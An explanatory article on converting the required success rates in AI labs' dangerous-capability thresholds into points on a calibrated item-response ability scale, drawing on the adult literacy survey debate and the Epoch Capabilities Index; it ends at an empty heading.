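# Expressing dangerous AI capability thresholds as points on a calibrated ability scale

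## How a required success rate becomes a point on an ability scale

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of skill at which an AI developer or a government treats a model as able to contribute to severe harm and requires extra safeguards. Most published thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that do research or act on their own. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, evaluators usually give it threshold tasks, which are chosen to reveal the capability, and measure the share it completes. The threshold counts as met when that share reaches a required success rate, written p*.

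A success rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. The same model might complete 60% of one hacking test and 90% of an easier one. Psychometrics, the statistics of school and aptitude tests, handles this by placing test-takers and tasks on a single scale. Each test-taker has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the gap between them predicts how often the test-taker succeeds. On this scale, a required success rate on a given set of tasks corresponds to one ability value, the threshold point. Evaluators can then compare thresholds that different developers have set on different tests. They can also estimate where a model stands relative to a threshold if it has taken other tests on the same scale but not the threshold tasks.

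### What the companies have written

Developers first define the thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach one of two levels, High or Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic side by side. For hacking, OpenAI's High level applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model would qualify if it automated either complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

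Google DeepMind defines its hacking threshold by harm. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do, regardless of the harm that results. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore be High for OpenAI and still fall short of Google's threshold.

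Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four categories: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking is not one of them. For known weapons, the test is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them. The research category sets numerical conditions on labour costs and the pace of AI progress, not on task scores.

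Phrases like "reasonably hardened" and "significantly help" can be interpreted in many ways. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Anthropic and Google partly acknowledge this problem. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may be approaching a threshold, but these can draw on expert opinion as well as test results, and the company expects "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments.

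OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, shows how such a decision gets made. The Critical level for hacking requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met this level, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments but no success rate. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet it. The definition may change, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had meanwhile promised a revision of the framework.

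### From words to tasks and a pass mark

None of this wording can be placed on an ability scale until someone turns it into tasks and a required success rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to do this. Researchers assemble a suite of tasks that represent potential misuse, define the capability thresholds, and "map them to some concrete, measurable score" on the suite.

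That mapping has to come from the judgment of people who know how attacks work and what usually stops them. Calibration, which estimates task difficulties from the results of many test-takers, can show that one simulated break-in is harder than another, but not that an attacker who manages the harder one could also shut down a hospital.

Published results often omit this step. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported two OpenAI results on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into practice systems to retrieve hidden strings of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The increase is large, but determining whether either model was High also requires a pass mark and a reason to think the exercise resembles the operations in the definition.

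Anterola and colleagues go further and propose both a task and a passing mark. The task is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and a model passes if it completes at least one run with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 runs in 10 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 6 in 10, so both pass. Someone who thinks that criminals only adopt tools that work reliably might require 8 runs in 10 instead, and then neither would pass. The same dispute over the required success rate, p*, arose in adult literacy testing decades before language models.

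"Any complete run" also doesn't specify a required success rate, because the chance of seeing a complete run grows with the number of attempts. In ten independent attempts, a model with a true success rate of 6.7% has an even chance of at least one completion. In a hundred attempts, 0.7% is enough. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to fix the number of attempts, along with the tools and the computing budget.

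Setting a threshold also requires choosing whether the model does the tasks alone or helps a person do them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level depends on "automating" attacks, when models may give human attackers an enormous boost well before they automate anything. Tests in which the model works alone would miss that boost, and so would a threshold point computed from them, however precise.

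### The success curve

Suppose someone has chosen the threshold tasks and p*. A model's average score, though the simplest measure, is a poor basis for predicting its performance on other tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averages 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That figure is almost no help in estimating the model's chances on a particular AIME problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard, and it extrapolates poorly to other mathematics tests.

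Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind many standardised exams, replaces the average with a curve for each task:

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability of success, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its slope. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so a task's difficulty is the ability that gives an even chance of success. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one unit below it 27% of the time. The slope sets how sharply the task separates weak test-takers from strong ones. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty has an 88% success rate on a task with slope 2, but only 62% on a task with slope 0.5.

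(Notation varies. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write the curve as σ(aθ − b). In that form the even chance falls at b/a, so their b is not an ability value, and putting it into the formulas below would give wrong answers.)

Calibration estimates θ, a and b, which can't be observed directly, by finding the values that best predict a table of which test-takers succeeded at which tasks. This only works for tasks on which some test-takers succeed and others fail. If every test-taker has failed a task, the data show that it is hard but not how hard, and the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Threshold tasks are prone to this problem because their designers often intend them to be too hard for current models.

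The one-parameter version of the model gives all tasks the same slope and lets only the difficulties differ. The two-parameter version also estimates a slope for each task, which usually fits the data better. When the slopes are equal, a test-taker's estimated ability depends only on how many tasks it completes. If they differ, success on a steep task counts for more, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities, as Jo and Wilson note. A model that scores exactly p* on the threshold tasks may therefore come out slightly above or below the threshold point. A developer would do well to decide beforehand whether the score or the estimated ability determines if a model has reached the threshold.

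Neither version accounts for guessing. On questions with four options, a test-taker who knows nothing still gets about a quarter right, but both curves fall towards zero as ability decreases. The fit is worst at low abilities, which matters if the required success rate is not far above chance.

Evaluators who have each model's result on every task can fit a separate curve to each task. Often only the overall scores are public, so they fit one curve to the whole benchmark. In that curve, p is the expected score and b is the ability at which a test-taker should score 50%. Benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks tend to have gentle slopes, because models start to succeed at the easy tasks at much lower ability levels than the hard ones.

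### The conversion

For a single task, or for a benchmark with a curve of its own, the threshold point follows from a few lines of algebra. Set the expected success equal to the required success rate:

p* = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ* − b))

Dividing p* by 1 − p* gives the odds of success, and most of the right-hand side cancels:

p*/(1 − p*) = e^a(θ* − b)

Then take the natural logarithm of both sides, divide by a, and add b:

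θ* = b + ln(p*/(1 − p*))/a

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. At p* = 50% the odds are 1 and the logit is 0, so the threshold point equals the task's difficulty. At 80% the odds are 4 and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore moves the threshold point up by 1.39 logits on a task with slope 1, by 2.77 on a task with slope 0.5, and by 0.69 on a task with slope 2.

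Because of this, which of two thresholds is stricter can depend on the required success rate. For example, suppose a shallow task has difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, and a steep one has difficulty 1 and slope 2. At a required success rate of 50%, their threshold points are 0 and 1, so the steep task sets the higher bar. At 80%, the points are 2.77 and 1.69, so the shallow task sets it. This cannot happen in the one-parameter version, where the curves never cross.

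The formula can also convert a change in score into a change in ability without using the difficulty. If OpenAI's two capture-the-flag results came from the same challenges under the same conditions, and one curve describes the whole exercise, then the rise from 27% to 76% is an ability gain of 2.15 divided by the slope. The distance from either model to the High threshold remains unknown because there is no p* for that threshold.

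Most thresholds are based on a set of tasks. When each task has its own curve, the threshold point is the ability at which the average expected success over all the tasks equals p*. Every curve rises with ability, so the average does too, and exactly one ability matches any p* between 0 and 100%. No simple formula gives this ability, so a computer finds it by trial and error. Take three tasks with difficulties 0, 1 and 3, all with slope 1, and a required success rate of 50%. At ability 1 the average expected success is 45%, which is too low. At ability 2 it is 63%, which is too high. At 1.5 it is 54%, which is still too high, and halving the interval a few more times leads to about 1.27. For a required success rate of 80%, the same search leads to about 3.17.

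| Required success rate | Threshold point, one task (difficulty 0) | Threshold point, three tasks (difficulties 0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −0.47 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.27 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.14 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.95 |

Going from 50% to 80% requires 1.90 more logits of ability on the three tasks, against 1.39 on the single one, because the three tasks' difficulties are spread out. Someone with only overall scores who fitted one curve through the 50% and 80% points would get a slope of about 0.73 and put the 95% point at 5.30, when the true value is 4.95. Benchmark-level curves are decent approximations in the middle but get worse towards the extremes, which is a problem when p* is very high or very low.

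An average success rate of 80% can include a much lower rate on the hardest task. At an ability of 3.17, the expected success rates on the three tasks are 96%, 90% and 54%. If only the hardest task resembles a real attack, the 80% average greatly overstates the test-taker's chance of success at the task that matters. Adding a trivial fourth task, with difficulty −3, while keeping the required success rate at 80% lowers the threshold from 3.17 to 2.69, even though the danger hasn't changed.

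Averaging may also be the wrong rule. An attacker who must get through several stages in a row has to succeed at all of them, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages. If the three tasks were stages of this kind, and success at one were independent of success at the others given ability, a 50% chance of completing all three would require an ability of about 3.29, compared with 1.27 under the averaging rule. This difference of about two logits is larger than the step from 50% to 80% on a single task with a slope of 1, under either reading of that slope. A threshold stated as a percentage therefore also needs to specify the rule for combining tasks.

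### Zero, unit and human test-takers

The zero point and unit of an ability scale are arbitrary, because the curve depends only on a(θ − b). Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by ten if every slope is divided by ten. In the example, multiplying by ten and then adding 100 turns the difficulties 0, 1 and 3 into 100, 110 and 130, the slopes become 0.1, and the same 80% threshold is written as 131.7 instead of 3.17.

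Whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero point and unit by convention. A common way is to set the test-takers' average ability to zero and their standard deviation to one. Another is to assign fixed values to two reference models or benchmarks. In the one-parameter version with all slopes set to 1, the unit is already the logit, so the builder only has to choose the zero point.

Calling one model twice as able as another makes no sense, because a different zero point would change the ratio. If two laboratories calibrate separately, a score of 3.17 can represent quite different levels of skill at each. Their scores can be compared only after someone links the scales through shared tasks or shared test-takers, which does not always succeed. Even a single scale can shift when it is refitted. Zhou and colleagues warn that the parameters from such fits depend strongly on the systems and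 benchmarks used. A policy that set its limit at 131.7 would therefore also need to specify the calibration, and to convert the limit again after each refit.

Human results can make these numbers more familiar. The success curve can describe people as well as machines, so a group of people can enter the calibration as one more row in the table of results. Their score on the tasks under stated conditions is the human baseline. Suppose a group of security professionals averages 65% success on the three example tasks. An ability of about 2.14 gives an average expected success of 65%, so the group sits at that point on the scale, between the 50% and 80% threshold points.

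A single ability value describes a group less well than a person, however, when the group's members differ in ability. If half the members have ability 0 and half have ability 4, the group succeeds 50% of the time on a task of difficulty 2, the same as a group whose members all have ability 2. On a task of difficulty 5, the mixed group succeeds 14% of the time and the uniform group 5%. The ability value that evaluators assign to a mixed group therefore depends on which tasks its members took, and hard tasks make the group look stronger because its best members produce most of the successes.

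The success curve treats whatever ability and difficulty fail to explain as random noise, which is roughly reasonable for people. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption because their results shift with the phrasing of a question, the surrounding context and the settings used to generate text. A model's ability value therefore applies to a particular way of running it. A model with an ability of 2.14, next to the security professionals, should complete about the same share of the three tasks as they do, but it may well fail on different ones.

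## Adult literacy surveys: choosing the required success rate

In 1992 the US Department of Education tested 26,000 adults on everyday reading tasks, such as finding a fact in a newspaper article or writing a letter about a billing error. To tell the public what adults could and could not do, its analysts had to decide how often a person must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. They chose 80%. Critics argued that this made American adults look less literate than they were. A National Research Council committee advising the department preferred 67% in *Measuring Literacy* (2005).

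### Placing tasks on the scale

The test designers fitted a success curve to each task and reported ability on three scales from 0 to 500: prose, documents (such as forms and timetables), and arithmetic. To give the scores a concrete meaning, they used item mapping. The analyst picks a required success rate for a single task, called the response probability, and uses the conversion formula to place each task at the ability where a person has that probability of success.

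A task with difficulty 0 and slope 1 is placed at 0 on the scale for a response probability of 50%, at 0.71 for 67% and at 1.39 for 80%. Someone with an ability of 1 succeeds at this task 73% of the time, so they count as able to do it under the 50% and 67% conventions but not under the 80% one. Their ability is 1 in all three cases, because analysts estimate it from the person's answers without using the response probability.

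The billing letter shows the same shift on the real scale. The National Research Council places it at 246 points for a response probability of 50%, 264 for 67% and 280 for 80%. These figures agree with the formula. One unit of ability equals about 55 points on the prose scale, and the letter's curve has a slope of about 2.3, so requiring 67% should add 17 points to the 50% location (246.5 before rounding), and requiring 80% should add 34. The average prose task has a shallower curve and shifts more, from 225 at 50% to 269 at 80%.

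Changing the required success rate can also reverse the order of difficulty of tasks with different slopes. At 50%, underlining a sentence that explains an action in a short article is at 169, and finding one piece of information in a sports article is at 171. At 80%, the underlining task is at 224 and the sports task is at 210.

The designers then divided each scale into five levels. Level 2 ran from 226 to 275 and Level 3 from 276 to 325, so the letter was a Level 3 task if the required success rate was 80% and a Level 2 task if it was 67% or 50%. The National Research Council estimates that 55% of people in Level 2 would succeed at the letter, but a reader who learns that it is a Level 3 task will probably assume that they can't write it.

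### Where the 80% came from

The 1992 adult literacy survey largely inherited its required success rate of 80%. In the early 1980s, analysts at the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, adopted that rate so that students they described as able to do something would very probably succeed at it. A 1985 survey of young adults used the same rate, and the designers of the 1992 survey kept it, partly so that they could compare results. By then the schools assessment had switched to 65%, so adults faced a stricter standard than children. In a 1994 memo, the schools assessment's technical director defended 65% as a reasonably high chance of success that suited the students' actual performance, but conceded that it was "arbitrary".

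The first report on the adult survey placed 47% of adults, about 90 million people, in the two lowest levels. It did not mention the response probability used to map the tasks. Most of the adults in those levels had told interviewers that they read and wrote English well or very well. Two researchers, Sticht and Armstrong, suggested that the convention of requiring an 80% chance of success could explain some of the gap between these self-ratings and the survey results.

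Kolstad, in *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, a chapter of the survey's own technical manual, calculated how much the convention mattered. The designers had based the levels on the demands that tasks make of a reader, such as how many pieces of information the reader must match and how much distracting text surrounds them. Kolstad held those demands constant for each level and worked out where the boundaries would fall at fifteen different response probabilities. Four of them give the range:

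| Response probability | Boundary between Levels 1 and 2 | Adults in Level 1 | Adults in Levels 1 and 2 | Adults in Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225 | 20% | 47% | 3% |
| 65% | 202 | 13% | 32% | 12% |
| 50% | 183 | 9% | 22% | 24% |
| 20% | 142 | 5% | 10% | 62% |

Each adult's score is the same in every row; only the required success rate changes. At 80%, the two lowest levels held 90 million people. At 65%, the schools convention, they would have held about 61 million, and at 50% about 42 million. Moving from 80% to 65% lowers the four boundaries by 23 to 30 points, roughly half the width of a level. The standard error of the national average on the same scale was 0.7 points, so this little-noticed convention affected the headline figure far more than sampling error did.

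### The bookmark method

The department ran a successor survey in 2003 and asked the National Research Council to recommend new levels for it. The council's committee set the boundaries between levels, called cut scores, with the bookmark method. By one estimate, more than half of US states were using this method for school tests.

Staff print the tasks in a booklet, one to a page, from easiest to hardest according to their locations at the chosen response probability, say 67%. Each judge reads a description of a level, such as "basic" literacy, and pictures a person who only just fits it. The judge then works through the booklet from the first page, asking whether this person would have at least a 67% chance of success on each task. The judge places a bookmark at the first task where the answer is no. The task just before the bookmark is the hardest one that this person should master.

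Staff then convert the bookmark into a score. They use the success curve of that last mastered task to find the ability that gives a 67% chance of success, then convert that ability to scale points. The judges also place a bookmark for each higher level. They work in three rounds, first alone, then after a discussion at their table, and finally after seeing what share of the population would fall below their cut scores. The median of the final round becomes the proposed cut score.

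This procedure uses the response probability twice, in the question to the judges and in the conversion, and in principle the two effects cancel. The tasks a person has a 50% chance of completing correctly are harder than those they have an 80% chance of completing correctly. If the judges have a fixed idea of the borderline person, they should therefore place the bookmark further into the booklet when the probability is lower, and the cut score should stay the same.

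### What the judges did

The committee tested this in July 2004 with 42 judges, all from adult education, at nine tables. Three tables worked with a response probability of 80%, three with 67% and three with 50%, and the committee asked them not to compare instructions. The National Research Council reports these median cut scores for the basic level, with the share of adults in 1992 who scored below them:

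| Scale | 80% | 67% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 226 (20.6% below) | 211 (15.5%) | 205.5 (14.1%) |
| Documents | 213 (18.2%) | 189 (12.0%) | 191 (12.4%) |
| Arithmetic | 283 (51.7%) | 244 (29.2%) | 235 (25.4%) |

The judges placed their bookmarks on nearly the same pages at all three success rates. For basic prose, the median bookmark was on page 6 at both 80% and 67%, and on page 8 at 50%. Page 6 converted to 226 points at 80% but only 211 at 67%. The judges working at 67% would have almost matched the higher score by choosing page 7, which converted to 225. Those working at 50% would have needed to go past page 10, which converted to 217.

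The pattern held across the three scales and three levels. In the first round, before any discussion, judges using 80% placed their bookmarks about two pages earlier than judges using 50%. They adjusted in the right direction but by much too little, so the cut scores rose by 1.33 points for each percentage point of response probability, or about 40 points between 50% and 80%. Misunderstanding does not fully explain this, since 27 of 37 judges correctly indicated in a later questionnaire which way they would have moved their bookmarks under a different probability. Plausibly, they had a rough sense of what "able to do this" means and applied it more or less regardless of the percentage in their instructions.

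Only eight to ten judges set each cut score, and not every comparison went the expected way. The intermediate cut score for prose was higher at 50% (277) than at 67% (270). Judges also differ among themselves. Using only sessions run at 67%, the committee estimated that a repeat with new judges could put the basic prose cut score anywhere between 200.5 and 225.5, a wider range than the gap between the 80% and 50% groups.

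### Why the committee chose 67%

The three groups arrived at different cut scores, so the choice among the three probabilities mattered. The committee decided on other grounds because nothing in the results showed that one probability was better.

It thought an 80% response probability was too strict for this survey. A licensing exam needs a high response probability because examiners must be confident that a candidate has mastered the material, but the literacy survey did not score individuals, and no decision about anyone depended on the result.

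Statistically, 50% is the best choice, because a success curve is steepest in the middle and flattens as it approaches 100%, so analysts can locate the 50% point most precisely. For the billing letter, the uncertainty spans 3 points at 50%, 4 at 67% and 5 at 80%. But judges complained that 50% was hard to apply, and the committee doubted that a 50% chance of success would make much sense to the public as a standard of competence.

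That left 67%, which the method's developers recommended and most practitioners used. People can think of it as succeeding two times out of three. It also has some technical support. The statistician Huynh showed that a correct answer to an open-ended question is most informative at the ability level where two-thirds of people succeed, though Kolstad points out that the best value moves back towards 50% when wrong answers are counted too. After a second session in September and small adjustments based on people's education and reading habits, the committee recommended prose cut scores of 210 for basic, 265 for intermediate and 340 for advanced.

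The committee expected some readers to complain that it was lowering standards. It called this a misunderstanding, since neither the test nor anyone's score had changed. The committee was right that adults' ability had not changed, but their labels had. In its experiment, 52% of adults fell below basic arithmetic with the 80% group's cut score, and 29% with the 67% group's. A newspaper reader who saw only those two percentages would reasonably conclude that adults had become much better at arithmetic.

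### Convention or cost of error

All of these numbers are arguably conventions. Kolstad notes that the argument from mastery requires a response probability well above 50% but is no reason to prefer 80% to 70%, 75% or 85%. The National Research Council calls response probabilities arbitrary. Practitioners have not settled on one value either. The South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 grade 3 reading sc ready standard setting report* (2017) describes a bookmark exercise that used 50%.

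The required success rate can be chosen by comparing the harm done by each kind of error. Suppose calling someone able who then fails does harm F, and calling someone unable who would have succeeded does harm M. If the person's chance of success is p, the expected harm is (1 − p)F for the label "able" and pM for "unable". "Able" is the less harmful label when p/(1 − p) exceeds F/M, so the odds at the required success rate should equal F/M. A response probability of 80% is therefore right if wrongly calling someone able is four times as harmful as the opposite mistake, 67% if it is about twice as harmful, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. The committee reasons similarly when it accepts that health specialists might want 80%, because misreading medical instructions can do serious harm.

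Someone still has to estimate the costs, and people will disagree about them, but this has a limited effect on the scale because a task's location depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. Doubling the ratio moves a task with slope 1 by 0.69 logits and the billing letter by about 17 points.

Kolstad also shows that the right response probability depends on the claim. An analyst who says that adults can do a task needs a high response probability, so that few people above the line would fail. Many users of the survey instead wanted to say what adults could not do. That claim requires that few people below the line would succeed, and Kolstad suggests a response probability of about 20% for it. Only 5% of adults fall in Level 1 by that standard, compared with 20% by the original one. The 15% of adults who are in Level 1 only by the original standard have some chance of doing Level 1 tasks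 but do not do them reliably, so neither "can" nor "cannot" describes them well.

For a dangerous AI capability, the more harmful mistake is usually to treat a model as unable when it can sometimes succeed. Attackers who can retry may need only an occasional success, so a required success rate of 20% or lower may be enough. With a slope of 1, that puts the threshold point at least 2.77 logits lower than the mastery convention of 80% would. Kolstad's case for a low response probability applies directly when a developer announces that a model is below a threshold, because that is a claim about what the model cannot do. A higher rate makes more sense where each failure uses up scarce materials or alerts the defenders. The July 2004 experiment also suggests that experts who set such thresholds may not adjust properly for the percentage they are given, so it would be sensible to give separate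 groups different percentages and compare the resulting threshold points.

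## The Epoch Capabilities Index: reading a benchmark score as an index value

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models and whole benchmarks on one scale, as the literacy survey did with people and reading tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the index and updates it as new results appear. A developer that states a dangerous capability threshold as a score on one of these benchmarks can convert that score into an index value and see which models are above and below it.

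### Fitting 1,324 scores

Developers rarely run every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because benchmarks can only be compared through models that have scores on several of them.

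They then fitted one success curve to each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so every predicted score starts at 50%. It then adjusts these values together to reduce the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values, called regularisation, makes the estimates more stable where there is little data. Fitting takes a few seconds.

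The data do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, as the reference benchmark and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Using a different reference benchmark changed the estimates very little.

For the public index, Epoch rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. One unit on the original scale equals about 23 index points, and slopes shrink by the same factor, so an index slope of 0.1 is ordinary.

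Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope, rather than one best value. For each model, Epoch reports the average of the plausible ability values with a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval, because every other model is measured relative to them.

By September 2026 the index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Index values mean little by themselves. Ho and colleagues related them to time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on the scale.

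### Converting a required score

*Methodology* gives the difficulty and slope of WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Neither is a threshold task, though WeirdML resembles the work described in thresholds for automated AI research.

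Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards once its expected score on WeirdML reaches 75%. The odds at 75% are 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Dividing by the slope gives 13.7 index points, which the developer adds to the difficulty:

145.4 + ln(0.75/0.25)/0.08 = 159.1

GPT-5, at 150, is below this threshold point, and a hypothetical model at 175 would be above it. The same calculation for other required scores gives:

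| Required score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Models below and above | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Models below and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 131.7 | Grok-2 (130.3), Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) | 140.2 | Grok-3 mini (140.1), Claude Sonnet 4 (140.2) |
| 50% | 145.4 | o3 (144.3), Grok 4 (145.9) | 145.4 | o3 (144.3), Grok 4 (145.9) |
| 75% | 159.1 | GPT-5 (150), none above | 150.6 | GPT-5 (150), none above |

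The models' values come from a table that Epoch AI published in late 2025, when the index had 39 benchmarks and GPT-5 ranked first. Refitting the index can shift these values slightly, so a model within a point of a threshold could end up on either side of it.

Raising the required score from 25% to 75% raises the threshold by 27 points on WeirdML, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but by only 10 points on ARC-AGI. The 20% and 80% standards from the literacy debate are 35 points apart on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

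The developer also has to adjust the required score the same way Epoch adjusts the data. Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Where it knows some tasks are faulty, it rescales so that the best achievable score counts as 100%.

The hacking benchmark ExploitGym has 898 tasks that require a model to exploit real software flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws permit the required attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. A required score of 50% then becomes 77% of what is achievable, which is 1.2 logits above the benchmark's difficulty, or 12 index points with a slope of 0.1. The distance is 16 points if the true ceiling is 60%, and 9 points if it is 70%. Epoch found that the choice of ceiling hardly affected its results for models, but a threshold is more sensitive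 to it.

When a benchmark's curve is not public, observed scores can still place a threshold between two index values. Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional capture-the-flag contests, is one of the few hacking tests in the general index. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at just over 17%, and TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%. With extended reasoning, these models have index values of 139.2 and 142.5, so a required score of 50% on Cybench probably corresponds to an index value between those two.

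Two models are too few to calibrate a benchmark, so a success curve drawn through GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't reliably give other thresholds. That curve would predict about 43% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than twice its actual score.

### How precise the threshold is

An error in the difficulty produces an equal error in the threshold. An error in the slope has no effect at a required score of 50%, but its effect grows as the required score moves towards 0% or 100%. If the true slope of WeirdML were 10% lower than estimated, the 75% threshold would rise by 1.5 points and the 95% threshold by 4.1.

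Errors in the score matter when a developer converts a measured result, such as a human baseline or a model's own score, to an index value. If a committee instead chooses 75% as the threshold score, that number has no measurement error, but the scores of the models compared with the threshold are still noisy.

A benchmark measures ability well only within a limited range, because near the flat ends of the success curve a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in ability. On a 40-task benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 20 completed tasks to 21 raises the index by 1 point, while going from 38 to 39 raises it by 7.

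The conversion doesn't work for a score of 40 out of 40, because the odds are infinite. Epoch therefore records a perfect score as 99.9%. According to AI World, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed every Cybench task on the first attempt. This puts the model's ability well above the benchmark's difficulty, but the score can't show by how much.

A benchmark score gives a less precise estimate of ability near 0% and 100%, even though scores scatter less there. In Epoch's current model, the scatter at an expected score p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), but the steepness of the success curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks faster. The error in ability is the scatter divided by the steepness, so it grows as 1/√(p(1 − p)).

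For illustration, take WeirdML's curve and assume standard errors of 2 points in the difficulty and 10% in the slope. Assume also that scores scatter by 5 percentage points at the middle of the curve. The resulting standard errors, in index points, are:

| Score to convert | Index value | Error from difficulty | Error from slope | Error from score | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
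| 75% | 159.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 182.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 202.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 14.0 |

With these errors, a 95% interval for the 75% threshold runs from about 152 to 167, so GPT-5 is still clearly below it and the hypothetical model at 175 is above it. The 95% interval for the 95% threshold runs from 168 to 196, which includes 175, so we can't say with confidence whether the model is above or below that threshold. The errors are the same size at 25%, 5% and 1%, which matters for anyone who chooses a very low required score.

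The combined column treats the three errors as independent. Epoch AI notes that ability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in its fit, so simply adding the errors can be misleading. A better method uses the thousands of sets of parameter values that the fit produces, all of which are plausible given the data. The developer calculates the threshold point in every set and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. The share of sets in which a model's ability exceeds the threshold is the probability that the model has crossed it.

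### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their index somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most of the data comes from the flat lower end of the curve. Low scores show that a benchmark isn't easy, but they put almost no upper limit on its difficulty.

If the best model, with an ability of 150, scored 2% on a new hacking benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty would be 168.5 with ARC-AGI's slope or 198.6 with WeirdML's. The score would fit both equally well, and only better scores from stronger models could show which is closer to the truth.

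Overestimating difficulty is an unsafe error for dangerous capabilities because it makes models look further from the threshold than they are. Threshold tasks are especially prone to this error because they are often too hard for current models. A developer might announce that its best model is almost 50 points below the threshold, then find after the next release and a refit that the gap had been less than 20.

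The threshold point depends less on the slope when the required score is close to what models have already achieved. In the example, a required score of 5% gives a threshold point of 154.5 with the steep slope and 161.8 with the shallow one, a difference of about 7 points. The difference is 30 points at a required score of 50%.

### Reading a specific danger from a general score

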